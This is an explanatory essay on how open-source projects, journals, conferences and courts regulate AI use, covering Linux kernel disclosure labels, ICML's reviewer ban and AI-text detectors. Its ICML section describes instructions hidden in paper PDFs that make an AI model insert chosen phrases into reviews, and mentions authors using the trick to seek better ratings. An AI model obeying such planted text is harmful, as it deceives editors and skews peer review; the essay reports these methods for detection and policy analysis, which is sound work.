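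Many reviewers are volunteers. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes a traditional expectation that contributors understand their patches and put in enough effort to justify the reviewer's attention. AI weakens this expectation because an agent can write a thousand lines in minutes, while a reviewer still has to work out what they do. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, complain in their guidelines about obviously AI-generated thousand-line pull requests that add features nobody asked for. A careless contributor usually risks only a closed pull request and leaves the project to find the errors, whereas a lawyer who files a careless brief risks a fine and faces an opposing side with a reason to find them.

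A reviewer of the Linux kernel's memory management code stepped down over the time lost to bad AI patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that AI bug reports had made the kernel's security mailing list almost unmanageable (GamingOnLinux, 2026). Many of the reports were duplicates because people who use the same tools tend to find the same bugs. But Torvalds has also credited AI-written fixes with most of the progress in a recent kernel version (Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*), so a project that refuses all AI work also loses good work.

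### What 281 policies require

Hora and colleagues found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub. They read and classified these policies, along with those of 36 other well-known projects and organisations.

| Provision | Policies | Share of 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI-written code | 234 | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI-written code | 42 | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code | 189 | 67.3% |
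| Requires disclosure of AI use | 137 | 48.8% |
| Makes the contributor accountable | 122 | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in communication with maintainers | 78 | 27.8% |

Most of these projects therefore accept the tool and regulate the person who uses it. The researchers found no policy for about 88% of the popular projects, and those with a policy may be the ones that had already had trouble. The study covers only what the policies require, and the researchers left the question of whether anyone follows them for later work.

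*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, put the permissive share at 78%. The rise to 83.3% is weak evidence that projects are becoming more welcoming, because the sample and the categories both changed. The earlier study grouped policies that discourage AI, such as that of the social network software Mastodon, with outright bans.

These rules are new. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 date from 2026, and about half have already changed. The rules also contradict each other. RustPython requires contributors to name the AI tool and model in the record of each change, while Requests, a popular Python library, makes them remove any line that credits an AI as co-author. Someone who sets up an AI agent to follow one project's rules can unknowingly break another's.

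### Why some projects ban AI

In April 2024 Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned contributions made with the help of AI. Its council cited concerns about copyright, quality and ethics, but said it could reconsider if someone made the case for a tool that didn't raise them. A month later NetBSD, another operating system, began requiring its developers to presume that AI-generated code is "tainted" and to get written approval from the core team before adding it. QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, announced in 2025 that it would decline any contribution believed to contain or derive from AI output.

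QEMU's reason for its ban was legal. Its contributors sign off each change under the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The maintainers doubted that anyone could honestly state this about AI output while its copyright status was unsettled. A model can also reproduce parts of its training data almost word for word, and tests and reviewers are unlikely to detect the copying. This is a respectable argument for a process rule, because the outcome is very hard to check and the harm might not appear for years. However, if a contributor hides the AI use, the project ends up with the same code, and the ban then helps mainly by showing that the project did not knowingly accept it.

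A rule that covers only the finished code cannot satisfy ethical objections to using AI, however good the code is. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, wrote in July 2026 that "there's no possible ethical use of generative AI" in open-source development today (Pinchart, 2026). Mastodon's maintainers discourage AI because they want to preserve genuine human interaction.

Immich, a program for storing photographs, asks people not to open AI-generated pull requests because they tend to need a lot of back-and-forth. A ban is a crude way to save reviewers' time, since it also excludes AI-assisted changes that would need no correction. It makes sense only if maintainers cannot easily tell which changes those are.

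Concern about quality is the weakest reason for a permanent ban, because maintainers can reject bad code whoever wrote it. The concern also fades as models improve, whereas better code doesn't resolve copyright or ethical objections. When a project gives several reasons for a ban, as Gentoo did, it is harder to tell when the ban should end.

### The kernel's label

Linux kernel maintainers decided at their 2025 summit that a human must answer for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the developer Sasha Levin promised to document these decisions but did not commit to enforcing them. The resulting policy shipped with Linux 7.0 in 2026.

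The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from signing off patches, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who submits a patch must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The kernel and QEMU use the same certificate, but the kernel's developers, unlike QEMU's, conclude that a person can vouch for code that a machine wrote.

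The policy also required contributors to disclose AI assistance in an "Assisted-by" line, which at first named the AI agent and the model version. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, developers had suggested in 2025 that such a record could help maintainers find every patch a tool had produced if it turned out to introduce a particular kind of bug. The record might also help them trace copyright problems.

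On 1 July 2026, Christian Brauner proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", short for large language model (Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*). He argued that naming models gave software companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. The maintainers adopted the shorter version, so nobody could use the label to trace a particular model's patches.

The proposal started an argument about whether the kernel needed a label. Few thought anyone could enforce it. Vlastimil Babka, in a message to which Stoakes (2026) replied, pointed out that people can deny using AI and that there is no definite proof, even when the signs are obvious. He thought this had probably already happened with memory management patches. David Hildenbrand agreed that enforcement was impossible, but he found it easy to catch people who use AI irresponsibly, and those were the people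 he worried about.

They disagreed more about the label's usefulness. Brauner called it "noise" in the permanent record, because it mainly helps reviewers decide how closely to read a patch and is irrelevant afterwards. Jeff Layton proposed abolishing it, arguing that the kernel was collecting flawed data for an unclear purpose. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* that the label was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel. Others wanted it to be more informative, for example by adding a comment on what the AI had done, from translating the description to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Ryabitsev (2026) had found it easy to teach an agent to add such details, for example that it had helped with design and tests.

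Later evidence supported the critics. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in a development version of Linux 7.3 carried the label, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it.

If AI had helped with 40% of the changes, three quarters of the AI-assisted changes would have been unlabelled, and they would have made up a third of all unlabelled changes. A reviewer could then learn almost nothing from a missing label. A label is informative, but it probably identifies the contributors who need the least scrutiny, since those who read and follow the documentation are likely to be careful in other ways too. Torvalds had expected this. In a message quoted in PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking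 about AI slop*, he wrote, "The AI slop people aren't going to document their patches as such". Journals that ask authors to declare AI use face a similar difficulty.

In October Levin proposed dropping the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman now agreed. Pinchart replied that clear expectations are necessary even if some people ignore them. This is a good argument where people comply once they know the rule, and better publicity might have raised the 10% considerably. But publicity would not have changed the behavior of those who left the label out on purpose, who are more likely to be hiding something a reviewer would want to know.

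By early November the Linux kernel documentation no longer contained the requirement. Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, but contributors are expected to explain this in the cover letter, an introductory message that does not enter the kernel's permanent record. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, objects that nobody will now be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect. It also argues that the kernel's licence could become unenforceable in the United States, where AI output has no copyright protection and people who claim copyright must identify the AI-generated parts. The worry about defects is reasonable, but the label would not have settled it, because most AI users left it out. The legal argument seems overstated, because the kernel also contains decades of human-written code whose copyright does not depend on the label.

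### Contributors who can explain their code

The maintainers of systemd, a program that starts and manages other software on most Linux systems, require contributors to understand the code they submit. Brauner quoted their policy in the July debate, and Maiolino (2026) called it "very reasonable". Contributors must take full responsibility for their changes and be able to explain why they made them as they did. They should think and plan before using AI for routine work, and they may not credit it as an author. Those who cannot show that they understand their code lose the maintainers' trust and may lose the right to contribute.

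Torvalds similarly wants kernel developers to understand what they are doing and sees no point in regulating their tools. In October he sarcastically suggested banning compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, so that developers would have to prove their understanding by writing the instructions themselves.

Nobody can check whether a contributor followed the requirement to think before using AI. The duty to explain is easier to test, because a reviewer can ask why the code takes one approach rather than another. It is also useful because, if the code breaks a year later, the project will want to ask somebody who knows how it works.

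However, a contributor can paste the reviewer's question into an AI model and send back the answer. Kernel maintainers describe people who do this. The reviewer then gets the model's answer through a slow and unreliable intermediary, and could have asked the model directly. The mathematician at a seminar has to answer on the spot, but a contributor replying by email or on GitHub has plenty of time to consult the model.

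This helps to explain why 78 policies forbid AI in communication, twice as many as permit it, even though most projects accept AI-written code. DuckDB, a database program, lets maintainers hide comments that they believe an AI wrote. Such a rule preserves the test of understanding, but it depends on recognising AI prose and could penalise people who use AI to translate their replies. Directus, a tool for managing data, explicitly permits using AI to translate and draft communication. For a large change, a short live conversation would be a better test, though it would take time that maintainers are trying to save.

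### How far passing tests can replace review

Software seems well suited to an outcome rule, because a computer can run thousands of tests on a change with almost no effort from the reviewer. If the tests covered everything that matters, a project could merge any code that passed, however the contributor wrote it.

SWE-bench is a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, and it counts a solution as correct if it passes the relevant tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines how often maintainers would agree with those tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects decided whether they would merge each of 296 AI-written changes. They also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those.

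METR treated the 68% as a perfect score, to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewers. A model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers' objections included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the original problem.

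The AI agents could not revise their work in response to comments, as human contributors normally can, so the study does not show that half of the changes were useless. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current models are much better at programming. An earlier METR study, from August 2025, found a similar gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of 18 tasks from two large projects, but none of its solutions was ready to merge, because of problems such as missing tests, untidy formatting and poor code quality.

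Unlike Volkswagen's engines, these agents did not contain software that detected the test. Tests leave out much of what a maintainer cares about, such as whether the next person can understand the code or whether the change repeats something the project already has. Some of this could be added to the tests, because software can check formatting and measure how much of the code the tests cover, but deciding whether a feature is worth maintaining for ten years takes judgement.

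Tests are also less informative if the contributor's AI writes them along with the code. The policy of Apache Flink, a data-processing system, lists "tests that do not exercise the change" among the signs of unrefined AI work. Such tests pass whether or not the code works. The kernel's rules for AI-found bugs partly address this problem by requiring an AI assistant to try to build a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, then write a fix and confirm that it works, if possible with the reproducer. If the bug occurs before the fix and not after it, the maintainer has evidence that is hard to fake and quick to check. Any failure to complete these steps must be disclosed in the report. The rules also prohibit the assistant from sending anything itself, so that a person has to review the result first.

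This procedure is a process rule in form, but much of its value lies in the evidence it gives the maintainer. It also makes the submitter do more of the checking. Other projects are moving in the same direction. Hora and colleagues list AI policy revisions whose authors described them as requiring "proof that AI-assisted PRs actually work" and making contributions depend "on evidence, not permission".

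### Rationing submissions

Even a perfect test of quality would leave projects with too many submissions if a person had to reject each bad one. Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week, and needs an hour to review a good pull request and 15 minutes to recognise and reject a bad one. That is just enough time for eight of each. If AI raises the number of bad ones to 32, rejecting them takes eight hours and leaves time to review only two good ones. An outcome rule that judges only the code would appear to work perfectly, because no bad code gets into the project, but six good contributions would go unreviewed every week.

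A volunteer project cannot fine strangers to discourage careless submissions, but it can spend less time on each bad submission or admit fewer of them. If the maintainer in the example took only three minutes to reject a bad pull request, the 32 would take about an hour and a half, leaving time for all the good ones. This is probably why closing pull requests with little or no review is the most common countermeasure Hora and colleagues found, at 91 of 188. Another 39 were bans on users, and 26 were bans on autonomous agents, which submit work without human supervision. Quick rejection risks discarding good work that happens to look machine-made.

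A few projects restrict submissions before anyone reads them. Kilo Code, an AI coding tool, asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at a time. Docusaurus requires advance approval for significant changes, so maintainers can reject an idea from a short description without reviewing the code. PocketBase, a small database server, temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from anyone except existing collaborators because of AI spam.

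These limits do not require maintainers to find out whether anyone used AI, so contributors gain little by hiding it. But people can get around a limit per person by opening more accounts, and a limit on newcomers keeps out people who might have become maintainers. Hora and colleagues consider it unclear whether such measures are sustainable for a project in the long run. Ghostty, a terminal program, puts people who submit bad AI work on a public list that other projects can use. This gives people who value their reputation a reason to be careful, but it hardly affects someone with a throwaway account, and a mistaken entry could seriously harm an honest beginner.

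AI can also reduce the work of reviewing code. The kernel project has introduced a review bot called Sashiko and secured funding to use Meta's AI models on patches, according to Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. Several models examine each patch to reduce the number of false alarms, which maintainers have to investigate. Kroah-Hartman estimated in 2026 that at least a third of what the best tools report about kernel security is wrong or harmful. Contributors with access to the same models could run them before submitting, which would catch many errors at their own expense. But they could also keep revising a patch until the bot reported no problems, whether or not the code had improved. Many small projects also have no company to pay for the bot.

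## Scientific publishing: a duty to declare AI and a ban on AI in reviews

Journals and conferences, like open-source projects, rely on volunteers to judge work by strangers. In peer review, a few researchers from the same field read a paper and advise an editor or committee whether to publish it. They check the reasoning and methods but rarely repeat the experiments, so errors can go unnoticed for years. Publishers have therefore made rules about how papers are written and reviewed. Most leading journals require authors to declare their use of AI, and many computer science conferences forbid or restrict its use in reviews.

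### How often authors declare AI

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 leading journals and the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. By January 2025 about 70% of the journals had a policy on AI in writing. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu estimated the share of AI text in the papers by calculating which mixture of typical human and AI writing best matched the adjectives in the abstracts. From 2023 the AI share rose at journals with and without policies, and the growth rates did not differ significantly.

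This is a weaker criticism of the policies than the paper's title suggests. Nearly all the journals that require disclosure allow AI for writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect their rules to reduce its use. A fairer test is whether authors disclosed it. He and Bu searched the full texts of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI. The rate was rising, but in early 2025 it was only 0.43%, or about one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI. About two thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70% of journals had one, so the policies may have done little to prompt even these disclosures.

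The 40 to 1 ratio does not measure how often authors broke the rules, because many policies exempt language editing and the method can't distinguish polished text from generated text. The method also estimates the AI share of a large group of papers and can't identify individual ones. But even if 30 of every 40 authors had nothing to declare, nine of the other ten did not declare their AI use. The study's larger limitation is that He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so they could not compare a journal before and after, and some policies may have been too new to affect the papers.

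Declarations are much more common at computer science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found them in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, and in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. ICLR encouraged a separate section for the statement and threatened to reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. But ICLR authors also work in the field that builds these tools, and they wrote their papers later than most authors in He and Bu's sample, so the threat may explain only part of the difference between the two groups.

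Many of these statements contain little information. One appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, and overlap in authorship did not explain the repetition. It covers everything a reader might ask for, including a promise that the authors take full responsibility. It could be true of all 95 papers, since most authors mention only editing, but authors who were only pretending to comply could copy the same paragraph.

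Most statements did not mention responsibility (77% at ICLR and 98% at EMNLP), although 71% of the 109 computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey expected to see it. This omission probably matters little at a conference such as ICLR, whose rules make authors responsible anyway. A more serious problem is that authors mostly declare the uses readers care about least. Survey respondents thought disclosure most necessary when AI generates synthetic data and rarely necessary when it edits prose. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Authors may rarely use AI to generate synthetic data, or they may be less willing to admit it.

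Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template in which authors must also list the important tasks for which they did not use AI. An author who wanted to hide such a use would then have to make a false statement, whereas at present they can leave it out. ICLR has moved in this direction by making the section compulsory for 2027. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read the sections of 160 submissions. No authors claimed to have used no AI, and 24 sections described an AI that did research work largely on its own, such as running experiments. Some of the others were too vague to classify with confidence. For example, "Assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting the grammar or drafting the results.

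### Why honest authors stay silent

Disclosing AI use can make readers trust an author less. Leysen and colleagues summarise experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025), who found that people place less trust in those who disclose AI use, and by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), who found that people see known AI users as less competent. Readers penalise AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, and an "AI-generated" label does the most harm when readers take it to mean that no human was involved.

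A 2026 experiment by Akpinar and colleagues points the other way. Machine learning experts rated three versions of a paper's abstract, one written by people, one generated by AI and one edited by AI. Those who knew which was which rated all three higher than those who had to guess, and they chose the edited version most often. The results may conflict because the effect of a disclosure depends on what readers would otherwise have assumed. Disclosure would count against an author whose readers expect unaided work, but it may reassure readers who already suspect everyone of using AI. If so, the penalty for disclosing minor uses should shrink as AI becomes normal, though no experiment here tests that directly.

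Some reviewers are now AI models, so Leysen and colleagues tested whether these penalise disclosure too. They took 150 real ICLR submissions, changed only the AI-use section, and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers. Declaring AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings. All six reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything, and three gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. In a simulation where one of these AI reviewers decided alone, declaring such use led to the rejection of between 8 and 18 of every 100 papers that would otherwise have been accepted, beyond what a second review would have changed by chance. Real conferences use several reviewers, mostly human, and Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether the statement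 alone changes a human reviewer's rating.

Even a small penalty for declaring AI use can give authors a reason to hide it. Suppose a paper has a 27.4% chance of acceptance, which was ICLR's rate in 2026, and an honest declaration would lower this to 25%. Even if the conference rejects every paper whose authors it catches hiding AI use, hiding it gives a better chance of acceptance unless the conference catches more than about 9% of those who do. It is unlikely to catch that many of the authors who use AI carefully. As with the label on Linux patches, the rule mainly disadvantages the people who follow it.

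Authors may also fail to disclose AI use without any strategic motive. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who had worked with AI often could not remember a week later which ideas and sentences were their own. Some authors feel guilty about using AI, and policies seldom explain what to write. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a form that asks about each kind of use and drafts the statement. In a trial with 31 authors, it produced fuller statements, and authors were no less comfortable with them. Such a form helps people who are willing to disclose but forgetful or unsure, though it doesn't reduce the penalty for disclosing.

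### ICML's two policies for reviewers

Rules for reviewers are often stricter than rules for authors. The computer vision conferences CVPR and ECCV banned AI in reviewing in 2026, while the journals *Nature* and *PNAS* allow it only for improving the language. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had a ban in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, its organisers surveyed a small sample of past reviewers, of whom about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use AI. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain that they wrote two rules because any single rule would have alienated a large part of the community.

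Policy A banned AI at every stage of reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on Policy A only if those who also served as reviewers were willing to follow it. The organisers did not assign Policy A to any reviewer who preferred Policy B. Nearly everyone under the ban had asked for it or agreed to it, so ICML was a favourable setting for a ban.

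The organisers then checked. They hid an instruction in the PDF of each paper, invisible to a human reader, that told any AI model to include two particular phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the file and pasted the model's answer into the review form would usually submit the phrases too. (Some authors have used the same trick to ask AI reviewers for a better rating.)

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people under Policy A. The conference deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. ICML requires most submissions to nominate an author as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 had been nominated this way. ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, which also penalised co-authors who had written no review. The other 108 people had no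 paper that depended on their reviewing, so they faced a much lighter penalty for the same offence.

The organisers stressed that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Someone who read the paper closely and wrote a perceptive review with a model's help broke the rule just as much as someone who read nothing. The rule applied only to the process, not the outcome, and the organisers justified enforcing it on the grounds that reviewers had broken a promise.

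### Why the test almost never accuses an honest reviewer

The organisers drew the two phrases at random, separately for each paper, from a list of 170,000, which gives about 14.5 billion possible pairs. An honest review that happened to contain eight phrases from the list would contain 28 pairs, so the chance that one of them was the chosen pair would be 28 in 14.5 billion, or about one in 500 million. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban were honest and contained eight phrases each, the chance of even one false match would be about 0.0001, the same figure the organisers announced.

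Checking for two phrases instead of one makes false accusations much less likely. With one phrase, an honest review would match with a probability of 8 in 170,000, so 53,000 such reviews would produce two or three false accusations on average. People also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only reporting it.

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Its central idea is that the randomness must come from the organisers. A detector that looks for typical AI style may rarely be wrong on average, but it will always wrongly accuse someone who naturally writes in that style. A random phrase doesn't depend on anyone's style, so the guarantee holds for each reviewer, even as writing changes.

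### What the test missed

The 795 reviews are a minimum. The hidden instruction worked on most leading models more than 80% of the time, but reviewers could remove it, rewrite the model's answer or ask a question without uploading the file. The method was also public for almost the whole review period. The instruction therefore mainly caught people who pasted a model's answer without much thought. In Rao and colleagues' earlier tests, more than 94% of marked reviews kept the mark after another model had paraphrased them, but a person who knew what to look for could delete it.

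For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers anonymously after the conference, excluding those who had been caught. Of the 732 respondents under the ban, 22.5% admitted using AI. The 506 people caught were fewer than 5% of all reviewers under the ban. If the respondents were typical, the test caught fewer than one in five offenders. The share caught may be even lower, because offenders have less reason to answer a survey. Many of the offenders the test missed had probably done something milder, such as polishing their English.

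The ban had some effect. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some of the reviewers who would accept either policy to one of the two, then ran samples of their reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. Pangram classified 48% of the reviews written under the ban as entirely human, compared with 35% under Policy B. In the survey, 61.7% of the reviewers who explained why they had not used AI cited the policy.

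Reviewers broke Policy B more often than the ban. Of the respondents under it, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it explicitly prohibited, such as asking for a paper's weaknesses. They blamed heavy workloads and said the boundary was unclear. The boundary is almost impossible to enforce, since a conference cannot see whether a reviewer asked a model to explain a proof or to find flaws in it. Allowing AI for polishing also rules out some detection tools, as the organisers knew when they chose to allow it.

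### Did the ban change the reviews?

Kim and colleagues also randomized papers. Among those whose authors allowed either policy, they randomly moved 1,686 to Policy A and left 15,191 under Policy B. The conference accepted 27.0% of the first group and 26.5% of the second, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under Policy B were about 7% longer, and area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviews and recommend decisions, rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length removed about half of this small advantage. In a comparison of randomly assigned reviewers on the same papers, the quality ratings did not differ.

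This is good evidence that ICML's ban made little difference to decisions. It does not show that AI-written reviews are harmless, because both policies prohibited them and people broke both. Testing that would require comparing reviewers who used no AI with reviewers who let it write the whole review. Papers under Policy B could also have some reviewers who were following the ban, which would shrink any difference.

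Some reasons for a ban do not depend on the quality of the reviews. For 29.4% of main-track papers, authors insisted on Policy A, and some would object to a stranger's AI reading their unpublished work however good the review was. Among reviewers who had not used AI and explained why, 11.8% said that peer review is a job for people whatever AI can do. Measuring the finished work cannot resolve these objections, just as it cannot resolve ethical objections to AI-written code. But if most offenders go undetected, authors who ask for a review without AI often won't get one and won't know it.

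### ICLR's alternative: answer for what you submit

ICLR 2026 allowed authors and reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. During the review period, ICLR announced that it would act only on concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references, because detectors make mistakes. According to the ICLR (2026) retrospective, which covers some 76,000 reviews, the organisers ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs treated these flags as one sign among others when deciding whether a review was poor. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews lost their place in the reviewer pool.

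For papers, the organisers looked for fabricated references. Software compared each reference with several bibliographic databases and a web search. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked every flagged paper. ICLR rejected all papers with confirmed fabrications and let authors appeal. This is an outcome rule like Florida's for court filings, and it has the same weakness, since a paper with an unsound experiment can pass if its references are real.

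Responsibility has been harder to enforce for reviews, because a bad review rarely contains an error as clear as an invented source. Pangram estimated that 21% of ICLR's reviews were entirely AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The disclosure requirement evidently had not deterred reviewers from having AI write entire reviews.

### Could conferences measure the quality of a review?

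If they could, they would hardly need a ban. Three measures are available, and all have serious faults.

Area chairs can rate reviews, as they did at ICML. But in a 2022 experiment at the NeurIPS conference, people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding anything useful. Reviewers can lengthen a review with AI with almost no effort, so a reward based on such ratings would be easy to game.

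A conference can also test how well reviewers' scores predict its final decisions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) applied this test to about 8,000 ICLR papers that had at least one human and one AI review. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores ranked the accepted one higher 82% of the time and the AI scores 71%, where chance would be 50%. The gap doesn't show that human scores are sounder, because the scores helped to determine the decisions. ICLR had also told area chairs which reviews looked AI-generated, and they may have given those reviews less weight, which would make the AI scores worse predictors even if they were just as sound.

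The third measure is to plant an error in a paper and see who finds it. The organisers know the right answer, and the reviewers don't know they are being tested. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews noticed an inserted flaw, while GPT-4, an older AI model, could identify certain flaws. This result weakens the case for banning AI to protect quality. However, missing a single planted error is weak evidence about an individual reviewer. If careful reviewers find such a flaw one time in four, missing it is normal and no ground for punishment. Planted errors would be more useful for comparing policies across thousands of reviews. They also waste reviewers' time on papers that nobody intends to publish, and they don't test whether a reviewer recognises an original idea.

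### AI-text detectors and the people they wrongly accuse

General detectors such as Pangram analyze the text itself, so they don't depend on a hidden instruction and can find far more AI writing than ICML's test, but they also make more errors. If 21% of ICLR's 76,139 reviews were entirely AI-generated, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would falsely accuse the reviewers who wrote about 600 of them. At an error rate of 0.1%, the highest that audits of Pangram had found, it would wrongly flag about 60. Most accusations would be correct in both cases, but ICML expected that its own test would almost certainly make no false accusations.

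These errors affect some groups more than others. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often classified human-written reviews as AI-written if they had been polished with AI. Many conferences permit polishing, which is especially useful to people whose first language is not English. He and Bu also warn of false positives among non-native writers and in technical fields with formulaic prose. Using two detectors, as ICLR did, helps only if they make different mistakes, and a writing style that misleads one may well mislead the other.

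At ICLR, authors said 58 reviews were AI-generated. Pangram classified 50 of these (86.2%) as entirely AI and two (3.4%) as entirely human. Authors who complain are presumably reacting to the worst cases, so these figures are weak evidence of how well people recognise AI writing in general.

The position paper track at NeurIPS 2026 relied on a detector much more heavily. Position papers argue for a viewpoint, and the track required people to write the text, with AI limited to copy-editing or similar changes. NeurIPS explains that submitting AI-generated text "externalises the cost of verifying that work, imposing it on reviewers". Courts make the same argument about unverified citations. In June the organisers rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the submissions, without a normal right of appeal. They asked for proof that another 123 had followed the rule.

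Pangram divides a paper into passages and reports the share it considers AI-generated. The organisers used shorter passages than the default to reduce false accusations. When they tested the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, none scored 50% or more. This is reassuring but compatible with a true error rate of nearly 2%, or about 18 papers in a pool of this size. Writers today may also have picked up habits from reading AI prose, which a test on older papers would miss. The organisers tested different kinds of editing on only ten text samples, and ten correct results out of ten cannot exclude an error rate of 25%.

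The thresholds also depended on what authors had declared. A score of at least 80% normally led to a request for proof, and at least 90% to rejection. But 22 papers with scores of 50% or more were rejected because their authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. This gives authors who used AI a reason to disclose it, which most disclosure rules don't. It is harsh on honest authors whom the detector misjudges, because a truthful denial makes rejection more likely.

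Authors who had to prove their innocence could submit an online version history of the paper before and after AI editing, with an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance. Such a record is harder to fake than a signature, and the organisers expect this kind of record to become standard. But it has to exist before the accusation, so an author who overwrote each draft in a single offline file might have followed the rule and still be unable to prove it.

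## Witness statements and expert reports: when the process is the point

Most of the process rules discussed so far are substitutes for checking the result. Courts want lawyers to look up citations so that briefs are correct, and they would lose little if software could guarantee that instead. A witness statement is different, because how it came about is part of what makes it evidence. In many civil cases in England and Australia, witnesses give their account in a signed document before the trial, and the other side's lawyers then question them about it. The judge needs to know what the witness remembers, and a model can write a fluent, plausible and even true account that does not show this.

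Suppose a van in an accident was equally likely to be blue or green. The police report and the witness are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other. If both give the colour as blue, the chance that it was blue is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. But if an AI model drafting the witness statement took the colour from the police report, the two would agree whatever the witness remembered, and the chance would be 80%, the same as with the police report alone. The statement's sentence about the van would be the same in both cases, so the judge could not tell from it which figure applies.

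Software that tidies a witness's wording can also remove their doubt. If a witness tells a lawyer "I think it was about nine" and the software changes this to "I arrived at 9 p.m.", the statement sounds more certain than the witness was, and nothing in it looks wrong.

In the earlier illustration, a human check became less valuable as AI made fewer errors. This reason for restricting AI does not weaken as models improve, because a better model produces a more convincing account of something the witness may not remember.

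### New South Wales: a ban with exceptions

The Supreme Court of New South Wales probably has the strictest rules, set out in Practice Note SC Gen 23, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025). Chief Justice Andrew Bell issued it in November 2024, and it took effect in February 2025.

Clause 10 prohibits using generative AI to produce the content of witness statements, character references and affidavits (sworn written statements) because, under clause 11, these documents should reflect "a person's own knowledge". Clause 12 also prohibits using AI to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. Under clause 13, each document must state that AI was not used in these ways. A witness needs the court's permission to attach material that AI helped to create for the case, which the court gives only in exceptional cases. Attachments that already existed,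 such as an old business email, don't need a statement that AI was not used.

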